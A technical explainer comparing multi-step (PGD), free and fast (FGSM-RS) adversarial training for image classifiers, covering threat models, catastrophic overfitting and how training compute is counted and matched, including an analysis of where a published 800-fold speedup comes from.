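# Comparing free, fast and multi-step adversarial training at equal compute

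## What are multi-step, free and fast adversarial training?

Adversarial training helps image classifiers resist adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. The most direct defence is to attack the network during training and train it on the attacked images with their correct labels, but a good attack takes several gradient computations for every weight update. Free and fast adversarial training reduce this computation, and the researchers who proposed them claimed that the resulting networks were about as robust.

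### The threat model and the objective

Training or testing a model against "very slightly" altered images requires defining which changes the attacker may make. Researchers call this definition a threat model. Most work on low-compute adversarial training lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most a fixed radius ε (epsilon). A pixel value is the brightness of one colour channel at one point, on a scale from 0 to 255. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation, the full list of changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight levels up or down. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it is 4/255 or sometimes 2/255. The altered image must also stay within the valid range of pixel values, which takes one more clipping step that the formulas below leave out.

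Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f_θ the network and L the loss. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted perturbation of x that most increases the loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing θ to reduce that worst-case loss. If the loss were close to zero even at the worst perturbation of every image, no permitted attack could fool the network. Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so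 every practical algorithm approximates it.

The outer problem is easier to handle. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a descent direction for the whole objective. So the trainer can find the perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neither assumption holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

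Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack needs to be named because it can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### The single-step attack

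The cheapest useful attack dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

One forward and backward computation through the network (a "pass") shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise the loss. FGSM then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This would solve the inner problem exactly if the loss were linear within the permitted region. Where the gradient changes direction inside that region, FGSM can end up far from the point of highest loss.

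Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on these images, which was the earliest form of adversarial training. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger radii, a network trained this way overfits to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and has no robustness to attacks that take more steps.

### Multi-step training (PGD-K)

They addressed this with a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and corrects its direction after each one. PGD-K training does the following for each batch of training images.

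1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ with every entry between −ε and ε. (Some versions start from zero.)
2. Run a pass on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result back to the permitted range:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

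4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Run one more pass on the final x + δ and update the weights once, with learning rate η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

The clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 and α = 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. The seven steps add up to 14/255, which is enough to move a pixel value from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, with some room for changes of direction.

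Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD on an experiment with the inner problem. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and so claimed that a network trained against PGD resists a wide range of attacks, including every attack that relies on gradients alone. They conceded that isolated, far worse perturbations might exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

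Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Because the result depends on the attack, a robust accuracy figure has to come with the name of the attack used to measure it.

### Free training

The weights stay frozen while PGD runs, so K of the K + 1 passes in each round improve only the perturbation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, set out to recover that work. Adversarial training on ImageNet was then within reach only of laboratories with very large GPU clusters, and they wanted a version that a single workstation could run. Their starting point was that one backward computation can deliver the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. A single pass yields only one attack step, though, so they kept the same batch for m rounds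 in a row:

1. Set δ to zero, once, at the very start of training.
2. Take a batch, run one pass on x + δ, and keep both gradients, g_θ for the weights and g_x for the image.
3. Update the weights: θ ← θ − η g_θ.
4. Update the perturbation with a full-sized step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_x),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all.
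6. Move to the next batch and carry δ over as it stands.

The trainer divides the number of epochs (full sweeps through the training set) by m, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues claimed robustness comparable to PGD training with almost no more computation than ordinary training.

Free adversarial training makes some compromises that PGD training avoids. It computes each perturbation from the gradient of a network whose weights have since changed, and it starts each new batch with the δ left over from different images. The network also returns to each image less often, which could hurt learning. To test for this last effect, Shafahi and colleagues trained on clean images, replaying each batch m times without an attack. Small values of m had little effect on clean accuracy and large ones cut it sharply, but at m = 16 it was still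 above the 87.25% that a PGD-7-trained network reaches on CIFAR-10. In their adversarial runs, m = 8 gave the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and m = 4 on ImageNet, under each of the PGD attacks they tried.

### Fast training (FGSM-RS)

Each replay in free training is, in effect, an FGSM step. Why should free training work, then, when plain FGSM training fails? Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, noticed that free training starts each step from a leftover, non-zero perturbation, while FGSM starts from the unmodified image. They suspected that the non-zero start was what mattered. If so, the replays were unnecessary, and a random start would do. Their method, FGSM-RS (for "random start"), handles each batch like this:

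1. Draw every entry of δ uniformly at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run a pass on x + δ and compute the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Take one sign step of size α = 1.25ε and clip:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + 1.25\,\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

4. Run a second pass on the new x + δ and update the weights once, exactly as in PGD training.

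At a radius of 8/255, the step is 10/255. If the gradient is positive, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −3/255 moves to +7/255, and one that starts at +5/255 reaches +15/255 and is clipped to +8/255. Wong and colleagues claimed that FGSM training with this random start is as effective as PGD training and takes much less compute.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the step size. With a random start and a step of 8/255, Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44.01% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. A step of 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255, which always ends on the boundary of the permitted range, gave 0.00%. How the random start is drawn also matters. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had tried a randomised FGSM with a start confined to half the radius and a half-sized step. Wong and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST, a set of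 handwritten digits. Over ten runs, the older method averaged 34.58% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, while theirs averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

Why the random start helps is a separate matter, and here the original explanation has fared badly. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs perturbations from the whole permitted region, not only from its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed to a corner, and robust accuracy was unchanged (50.64% against 50.48%). They proposed instead that a random start followed by clipping simply makes the perturbation shorter. Averaged over random starts, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is at most

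$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2-\tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}$$

which for α = 1.25ε comes to about 0.89ε, or 7/255 at the usual radius. Over a shorter distance the loss is closer to linear, and a single step is a better approximation. If that is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well, and it did: 45.35% under the 50-step PGD attack, against 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping. On this evidence the random start is a way of taking a slightly smaller step.

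"Fast training" has since come to mean a family of methods. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods, most of them single-step variants that change the starting noise or add a penalty to the loss. For example, N-FGSM (2022) draws its noise from a range wider than ε and, according to *SORA* (2026), also drops the clipping step.

### Catastrophic and robust overfitting

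Much of that later work responds to catastrophic overfitting, the failure behind the 0.00% above. It occurs mostly in single-step training. Robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to near zero within one or a few epochs, while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training stays high or even rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case of catastrophic overfitting in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. They also found that FGSM-RS and free training can fail this way at larger radii. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, counts such an event only when accuracy under 10-step PGD drops by more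 than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

The cause is still under study. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches through one collapse and measured the training loss along straight lines from a running average of the weights to the current weights. The loss varied by no more than 7.5% along each line, but along the lines measured after the collapse, the model lost 69–77% of its robustness to 10-step PGD. Pan concludes that the training objective does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

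Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robust test accuracy late in training, while the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. It affects both multi-step and single-step training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, documented robust overfitting on four datasets. In their CIFAR-10 run with PGD training, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. Running a multi-step attack on a few training images, as Wong and colleagues did, can detect catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which shows only on images outside the training set. The two can also occur separately. FGSM training with a step small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting still lost about six points of robust accuracy between its best and final epochs. The usual precaution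 is to keep the checkpoint that scores best on held-out images, so a published robust accuracy may describe the best epoch or the last one.

### Datasets and networks

Most experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Tiny-ImageNet is harder, with 200 classes at 64×64 pixels, and ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, is the large-scale test. The most common small networks are ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, and its close variant PreActResNet-18. Wong and colleagues used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Pan and Yao use one or the other throughout. Mądry and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which have the same basic design but up to ten times as many filters per layer. The first ImageNet experiments with free and fast training used ResNet-50. Larger networks tend to reach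 higher robust accuracy under the same training method, so a difference between a WideResNet result and a ResNet-18 result may partly reflect network size.

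## How should the cost of a training run be counted?

Comparing multi-step, free and fast training requires a common unit of compute. Researchers report epochs, passes, seconds or floating-point operations, and a method can appear to use little compute by one measure and a lot by another.

### Passes per image

Forward-backward passes are the easiest unit to derive from the algorithms. For each image in each epoch, ordinary training takes one pass, PGD-K training takes K + 1, and FGSM-RS takes two because it is the K = 1 case. Free training takes one pass each time it replays a batch.

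| Method | Passes for the attack | Passes for the weights | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 per epoch |
| FGSM-RS | 1 | 1 | 2 per epoch |
| PGD-7 training | 7 | 1 | 8 per epoch |
| PGD-K training | K | 1 | K + 1 per epoch |
| Free training | shared | shared | 1 per replay |

The total number of passes in a training run is the number of passes per image in each epoch, multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs. Thirty epochs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take 3 million single-image passes with FGSM-RS and 12 million with PGD-7.

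Some authors leave the final pass out of the count. Wong and colleagues describe K-step training as typically K times slower than ordinary training, as do Johnson and Rim (2026) in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, while Shafahi and colleagues use K + 1. The difference hardly matters at K = 40, but at K = 1 a factor of K would imply that fast training takes the same compute as ordinary training, when it takes twice as much. Elsewhere in their paper, Wong and colleagues correctly count one epoch of FGSM-RS as two epochs of ordinary training.

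Counting passes also assumes that a backward pass takes the same compute whether it produces the image gradient, the weight gradient or both. This seems nearly true for free training. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and free training at m = 8 took 785 minutes with the same number of passes.

### What an epoch means

Free training usually divides the planned number of epochs by m, the number of consecutive passes it makes on each image. A run of 80 "epochs" with m = 8 is therefore 10 sweeps through the training set, with 8 consecutive passes on each image per sweep.

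Eighty epochs of FGSM-RS would visit each image 80 separate times and use 160 passes on it. The free run is closer to 10 epochs of PGD-7, since both visit each image 10 times and use 80 passes on it. However, free training updates the weights after every pass, while PGD-7 updates them after every eighth.

Some published comparisons use different numbers of epochs for different methods. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their CIFAR-10 models for 30 epochs, except for free training, which needed 96 to get comparable results. Wong and colleagues also used 96 epochs for free training, and if both papers counted epochs the same way, the free run made 12 sweeps through the data and 96 passes per image. FGSM-RS made 60 passes per image and PGD-10 made 330. On that count, free training used less than a third as many passes as PGD-10, despite having over three times as many epochs.

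Papers can still leave it unclear what counts as an epoch of free training. Pan and Yao trained every method in their benchmark for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, free training took 1,979 seconds and plain FGSM training took 1,996. If a free epoch meant one pass per image, free training should have taken about half as long as FGSM. The times suggest something closer to two passes per image per epoch, but the paper doesn't report how it counted free epochs or the value of m, the number of times free training replays each minibatch.

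### Checking the count against the clock

Wong and colleagues timed three methods on the same GPU (a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti) with the same network. An epoch took 13.08 seconds with free training, 25.36 with FGSM-RS and 104.94 with PGD-7. FGSM-RS therefore took 1.94 times as long as free training and PGD-7 took 8.02 times as long, compared with the 2 and 8 expected from counting forward-backward passes.

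Other timings agree less well with the predicted ratio. The table compares the predicted and measured ratios, using timings from Shafahi and colleagues and from Johnson and Rim's MNIST experiments.

| Timing | Methods compared | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS to free | 2 | 1.94 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 to free | 8 | 8.02 |
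| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-7 to ordinary | 8 | 6.95 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-7 to ordinary | 8 | 6.36 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 to ordinary | 3 | 2.53 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ImageNet | PGD-2 to free | 3 | 3.46 |
| Johnson and Rim, MNIST | PGD-40 to ordinary | 41 | about 20 |

On CIFAR and ImageNet the count is off by a fifth at most, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. On MNIST it is off by a factor of two, and Johnson and Rim's measurements help to show why. They timed PGD training with 1 to 40 steps and found that the seconds per epoch followed a straight line:

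$$T(K)\approx 5.4+2.65K$$

They read the 5.4 seconds as the time for an ordinary training epoch and the 2.65 seconds as the time for one attack step over the whole training set. An attack step therefore took about half as long as a training step. Their network was small and their batches held only 30 images, so work done once per batch, such as loading data and updating weights, probably took up much of each training step.

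The K + 1 rule is the special case in which the two numbers in the formula are equal. Fitting the formula to the FGSM-RS and PGD-7 timings of Wong and colleagues gives about 12.1 + 13.3K seconds, which is close to that case. Two points always fit a line, so this does not test whether time is linear in K. The pass count should predict training time better when the network is larger and data loading is faster. Slow data loading narrows the measured gap between ordinary and multi-step training, because PGD-7 loads a batch once for every eight passes and ordinary training loads one for every pass.

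### When passes do not cost the same

Some methods do work that the count misses altogether. GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed against catastrophic overfitting, adds this term to the loss of FGSM training, where η is random noise within the radius:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\;\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

The penalty is small when the image gradient has the same direction at both points, which is when a single step works well. GradAlign takes more compute than one pass on top of FGSM's two, even though FGSM already computes the gradient at x. The trainer has to reduce the penalty by changing the weights, and the penalty is itself computed from gradients, so the software must record the first backward computation and differentiate through it. This is called double backpropagation.

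Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured GradAlign as three times slower than FGSM on an NVIDIA V100. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, reports a threefold speedup over GradAlign at matching robustness. Pan and Yao's timings on CIFAR-10 agree with both, with GradAlign taking 5,612 seconds and N-FGSM 1,941, a ratio of 2.9. On Tiny-ImageNet the ratio grew to 4.4 (35,944 seconds against 8,163). On that dataset, GradAlign, a single-step method meant to be faster than multi-step training, was slower than PGD training, which took 28,575 seconds.

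Training time also depends on whether passes can run in parallel, since two parallel passes can take much less time than two sequential ones on a GPU with spare capacity. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) proposes a variant of GradAlign that aligns the network's outputs instead of its gradients. This avoids double backpropagation and lets the trainer process two sets of images in parallel as one batch. The steps of a PGD attack cannot run in parallel because each starts from the result of the one before.

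Image size also affects how long a pass takes. For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues resized training images to 160 pixels in the first phase and 352 in the second, and used whole images in the third. Every phase used two passes per image, but an epoch took about 20 minutes in the first, 53 in the second and 96 in the third.

Mixed precision, which does part of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, also changes training time without changing the number of forward and backward passes. It shortened an ImageNet epoch of free training by 26%, from 34.04 minutes to 25.28, but shortened the whole-image epochs of FGSM-RS by only 16%.

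Training time also depends on hardware and code. When Wong and colleagues ran the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues on their GPU, an epoch took 1,456 seconds, fourteen times as long as with their own PGD-7 code. Both versions make eight passes per image, but the older one uses a wider network and full precision. Training times reported in different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers describe the same algorithm.

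### Memory

A run also has to fit in GPU memory, which neither seconds nor passes measure. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-MEP-CS, a fast method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, had a peak memory use of 21.21 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM, but took only 30% longer. Stored perturbations probably explain the difference in memory. *SORA* notes that some fast methods start each attack from perturbations they saved earlier in training.

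A rough calculation supports this. Storing one perturbation for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 100,000 training images, at four bytes per value, takes 4.9 GB, and doing the same for CIFAR-10 takes 0.6 GB. FGSM-MEP-CS uses 16.7 GB more memory than N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet and 2.3 GB more on CIFAR-10, between three and four times the size of the stored perturbations in both cases. If the extra memory does come from storing data for each image, it grows with the number of training images and their resolution, and training on ImageNet would be infeasible without moving that data off the GPU. Even the Tiny-ImageNet run would not fit on the 11 GB card that Wong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

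Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, but in Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs it only raised the peak memory of PGD training from 1.30 to 1.39 GB and the training time by about 1%.

### FLOPs and energy

A pass through a large network takes more computation than a pass through a small one, and counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) puts both on one scale. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) counted FLOPs for 320 models they trained on CIFAR-10. A forward pass takes 10.5 billion operations in WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion in WideResNet-70-16. FGSM-RS, with two passes, therefore takes about as much computation on the larger network as PGD-14, with fifteen passes, takes on the smaller one.

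FLOP counts also capture fractions of a pass. TRADES, a popular alternative loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed image, needs an extra forward computation. Debenedetti and colleagues put the increase in compute at a factor of 1.3 for training with one attack step and 1.08 with ten. The same addition is a larger share of the total for a method that uses less compute, so a quoted overhead means little without its baseline. For example, *TASER* (2026) proposes a penalty that makes a classifier smoother, which multiplies training time by 2.45 over ordinary training and by 1.17 to 1.27 over adversarial training.

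FLOP counts still depend on assumptions. The profiler that Debenedetti and colleagues used cannot measure the backward computation, so they assumed that it takes twice as many operations as the forward one. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary pass but would miss the double backpropagation in GradAlign. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) multiplies the FLOPs for classifying one image by 27 to estimate the FLOPs for one adversarial training step. If we count a forward-backward pass as three forward computations, this equals nine passes, which is reasonable for PGD-8 but 4.5 times too high for FGSM-RS.

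To measure energy use, Debenedetti and colleagues sampled the GPU's power draw during training, multiplied the average by the training time and the number of GPUs, and added 58% for cooling and other data centre overheads. They converted the result to money and emissions at $0.12 and 566 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. In their runs, electricity use rose almost in proportion to FLOPs (as FLOPs to the power 0.95), so the two measures would rank most methods in the same order. Measuring energy also gives a figure for money and emissions, which varies with the GPU's efficiency and the data centre's location.

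### What the reported cost leaves out

Most reported costs cover only the final training run. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is unusually open about what it leaves out. Its FLOP figures exclude logging, saving checkpoints, failed preliminary runs and the attacks used for testing, and the paper notes that nobody systematically recorded how long the exploratory runs took. Debenedetti and colleagues also leave out the validation they ran after every epoch.

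Validation can add substantially to the compute of a single-step method. Pan and Yao choose the best checkpoint by running a 10-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, which takes about 10,000 passes. If they do this after every epoch, it adds roughly 10% to an epoch of N-FGSM, which takes 98,000 passes on the remaining 49,000 images, and less than 3% to an epoch of PGD-7. Attacking 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would double the compute for N-FGSM. Wong and colleagues check for catastrophic overfitting with a 5-step attack on one batch of 128 training images, which takes only 640 passes, less than 1% of an epoch. But this check can't replace validation on held-out images because it doesn't detect robust overfitting.

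Failed runs matter more for single-step training because catastrophic overfitting can ruin a run. If a share q of runs collapses and the trainer notices only at the end, the expected compute for one usable model is the compute for one run divided by 1 − q. If one run in three collapses, a method that uses 2 passes per image per epoch effectively uses 3.

Selection among runs has the same effect. Johnson and Rim replace the attack with a penalty that needs only forward computations. They estimate that it takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch, and that 40-step training takes 8.7 times as much. However, the model they tested was the best of 25 random initializations on validation data. All 25 runs would take nearly three times as much compute as a single 40-step run of the same length. The compute used to search for hyperparameters should also be counted.

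### Four ways to match two methods

A comparison "at equal compute" has to fix some quantity and let the others vary. There are four common choices.

Comparing methods at equal epochs gives each the same number of passes through the data. Pan and Yao's benchmark does this and reports time and memory separately. The rule is simple, but it gives multi-step training several times more compute than single-step training, and it is ambiguous for free training, where repeated passes over the same minibatch may or may not be counted as separate epochs.

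With equal passes, each method gets the same number of forward and backward computations, so a method that needs fewer passes per epoch trains for more epochs. This comparison does not depend on the GPU. Wong and colleagues ran it on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, giving free training the schedule and other settings they had used for FGSM-RS. After 15 epochs, with half the passes of FGSM-RS, free training reached 22.18% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. After 30 epochs, with equal passes, it reached 27.08%, against 30.18% for FGSM-RS. More than half of the gap at 15 epochs therefore came from the unequal number of passes. They cautioned that they had not tuned these settings for free training.

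Wall-clock time is the measure closest to what a practitioner pays for, because it includes double backpropagation, data loading and everything else that happens during the run. But a comparison at equal wall-clock time holds only for one GPU, one codebase and one level of numerical precision.

A time-to-target comparison fixes a robust accuracy under a named attack, rather than a compute budget, and measures how long each method takes to reach it. Wong and colleagues set the target at 45% on CIFAR-10 and found that FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs (30 passes per image), PGD-7 needed 10 (80 passes) and free training needed 80 (80 passes). They identified these minimums by training each method for various numbers of epochs, and the reported minutes do not include that search.

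These choices can change which method ranks first. Suppose one epoch takes 8 passes and 80 seconds with PGD-7, 2 passes and 20 seconds with a single-step method, and 3 passes and 60 seconds with a single-step method plus a GradAlign-style penalty. The accuracies below are invented. Each comes from a separate run with a learning-rate schedule fitted to its length, and the number of epochs is in brackets.

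| Way of matching | PGD-7 | Single-step | Single-step with penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs (30) | 50% (30) | 46% (30) | 47% (30) | PGD-7 |
| Equal passes (240 per image) | 50% (30) | 51% (120) | 52% (80) | Single-step with penalty |
| Equal time (2,400 s) | 50% (30) | 51% (120) | 48% (40) | Single-step |
| Time to 45% | 800 s (10) | 400 s (20) | 1,200 s (20) | Single-step |
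| Time to 52% | 3,600 s (45) | never | 4,800 s (80) | PGD-7 |

The penalty method comes first on passes only because the count leaves out its double backpropagation, and it comes last on equal time. The ranking also changes with the target, because the single-step method is the quickest way to modest robustness but in this example levels off before 52%, however short its epochs are. A published time to target therefore describes one point on the curve. If Wong and colleagues had set their target at 50% instead of 45%, a different method might have come first.

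## How much of the published speedup comes from the method itself?

The best-known speed claim for single-step training comes from Wong and colleagues, who used FGSM-RS to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 in 6 minutes. They compared this with published times of 80 hours for PGD training and 10 hours for free training. By these figures, FGSM-RS is 800 times faster than PGD training, but the PGD and FGSM-RS runs also differ in network, learning-rate schedule, numerical precision and code. The change of attack accounts for less than a threefold speedup.

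### From 83 hours to 6 minutes

Wong and colleagues timed the public code for PGD-7 and free training on their own GPU, so that the old and new times would come from the same machine. They then trained PGD-7, free training and FGSM-RS with a faster recipe, and looked for the shortest run of each that reached 45% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The last three rows of the table show these runs.

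| Run | Epochs | Passes per image | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,640 | 4,965.71 |
| Free training (m = 8), original code | 205 | 205 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, new recipe | 10 | 80 | 17.49 |
| Free training (m = 8), new recipe | 80 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM-RS, new recipe | 15 | 30 | 6.34 |

PGD-7 uses the same attack in the first and third rows, yet its time fell by a factor of 284. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS under the new recipe cut the time by a further factor of 2.8, close to the 2.7 ratio of their pass counts (80 to 30). FGSM-RS takes about a quarter of the time per epoch but needs 15 epochs, compared with 10 for PGD-7.

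Free training gained the least from the new recipe. Under the original code, it was about seven times faster than PGD-7, but under the new recipe they finished within three seconds of each other. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the learning-rate schedule, which helped free training less than the other two methods.

Free training's 80 epochs are 10 sweeps through the data, the same number PGD-7 needed. Free training saves compute only if its eight weight updates per visit to an image achieve more than PGD-7's single update, and at this target they did not.

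### The two borrowed techniques

Wong and colleagues took their new training recipe, a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic, from the top entries in DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks to a set accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In a run of N epochs, the cyclic schedule raises it in a straight line from zero to a maximum λ at the halfway point, then lowers it in a straight line back to zero:

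$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda\cdot\dfrac{2t}{N} & t\le N/2\\[2mm]\lambda\cdot\dfrac{2(N-t)}{N} & t>N/2\end{cases}$$

The 15-epoch FGSM-RS run used λ = 0.2, so the learning rate was 0.08 after three epochs, peaked at 0.2 in the middle of the eighth, and was back to 0.08 after twelve. The network makes large changes in the middle of training and small ones at the end, and can reach the usual accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Because the schedule stretches or shrinks to fit N, a short run still ends with a learning rate of zero. Wong and colleagues therefore trained a new model for every run length they tried, because a network partway through a long run would still have been in the middle of its schedule.

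The learning rate λ was set separately for each method, to the largest value at which the training loss did not diverge. This was 0.2 for FGSM-RS and PGD-7 and 0.04 for free training. The value for free training may be lower because the method updates the weights eight times in a row on the same batch, so a high rate would push them too far towards that batch.

Mixed-precision training uses less memory and runs faster on GPUs with circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, but very small gradients can round to zero. The usual protection, loss scaling, multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward computation and divides the gradients by the same constant afterwards. Wong and colleagues found that they could leave out loss scaling on CIFAR-10, which made training slightly faster.

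Neither technique depends on adversarial examples, so both speed up ordinary training too. Wong and colleagues wrote that their robust models took roughly as long to train as a quickly trained ordinary model. An epoch of FGSM-RS takes twice as many passes as an ordinary epoch, so the training times can only match if ordinary training runs for about twice as many epochs.

### The smaller network and the different code

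The two techniques don't account for the whole factor of 284, because the original PGD-7 code also trains a much larger network. According to the documentation of *cifar10 challenge*, the public code behind the baseline, that network derives from a 32-layer WideResNet, whereas the new runs all used PreActResNet-18.

The factor of 284 is the product of a 20.5-fold reduction in the number of epochs, from 205 to 10, and a 13.9-fold reduction in the time per epoch. A cyclic learning rate cannot shorten an epoch, so the second reduction must come from mixed precision, the smaller network and the new code. Free training's epochs also became 15 times shorter, which suggests that the cause was common to all the methods.

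Wong and colleagues give single-precision times only for ImageNet, where mixed precision made free training 1.35 times faster. If mixed precision helped about as much on CIFAR-10, the smaller network and different code together account for a factor of about 10.

| Change | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 205 epochs of PGD-7 reduced to 10 | 20.5 | Reported epochs |
| Single precision replaced by mixed precision | about 1.35 | Assumed equal to the ImageNet figure |
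| Smaller network and different code | about 10 | The remainder |
| PGD-7 replaced by FGSM-RS | 2.8 | Measured under one recipe |

The four factors multiply to about 780. On this estimate, the two DAWNBench techniques contributed a factor of at most about 28, and the method contributed a factor of 2.8.

Even the factor of 20.5 probably overstates the speedup from the cyclic schedule. The 10 epochs came from a search for the shortest successful run, whereas the 205 epochs were the length prescribed by the original recipe. A similar search with the original schedule might have found that PGD-7 reaches 45% well before epoch 205.

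The two baselines were also evaluated with a weaker attack than the new models. The published 45.80% robust accuracy for the original PGD-7 network comes from a 20-step attack without restarts. Stronger attacks lower this figure only slightly. On the same released network, Shafahi and colleagues measured 45.29% with 100 steps and 45.53% with 20 steps and 10 restarts. The original network is therefore very close to the 45% target.

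### What a 45% target hides

Wong and colleagues chose 45% because earlier work had reached that level. That made it a fair test of how fast they could reproduce the earlier results, but it was an easy target for PGD-7 under the new recipe. They also ran each method for longer, which shows the level each could reach with more training.

| Method, new recipe | Epochs | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50, 10 restarts) | Minutes |
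|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 60 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free training (m = 8) | 96 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 320 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

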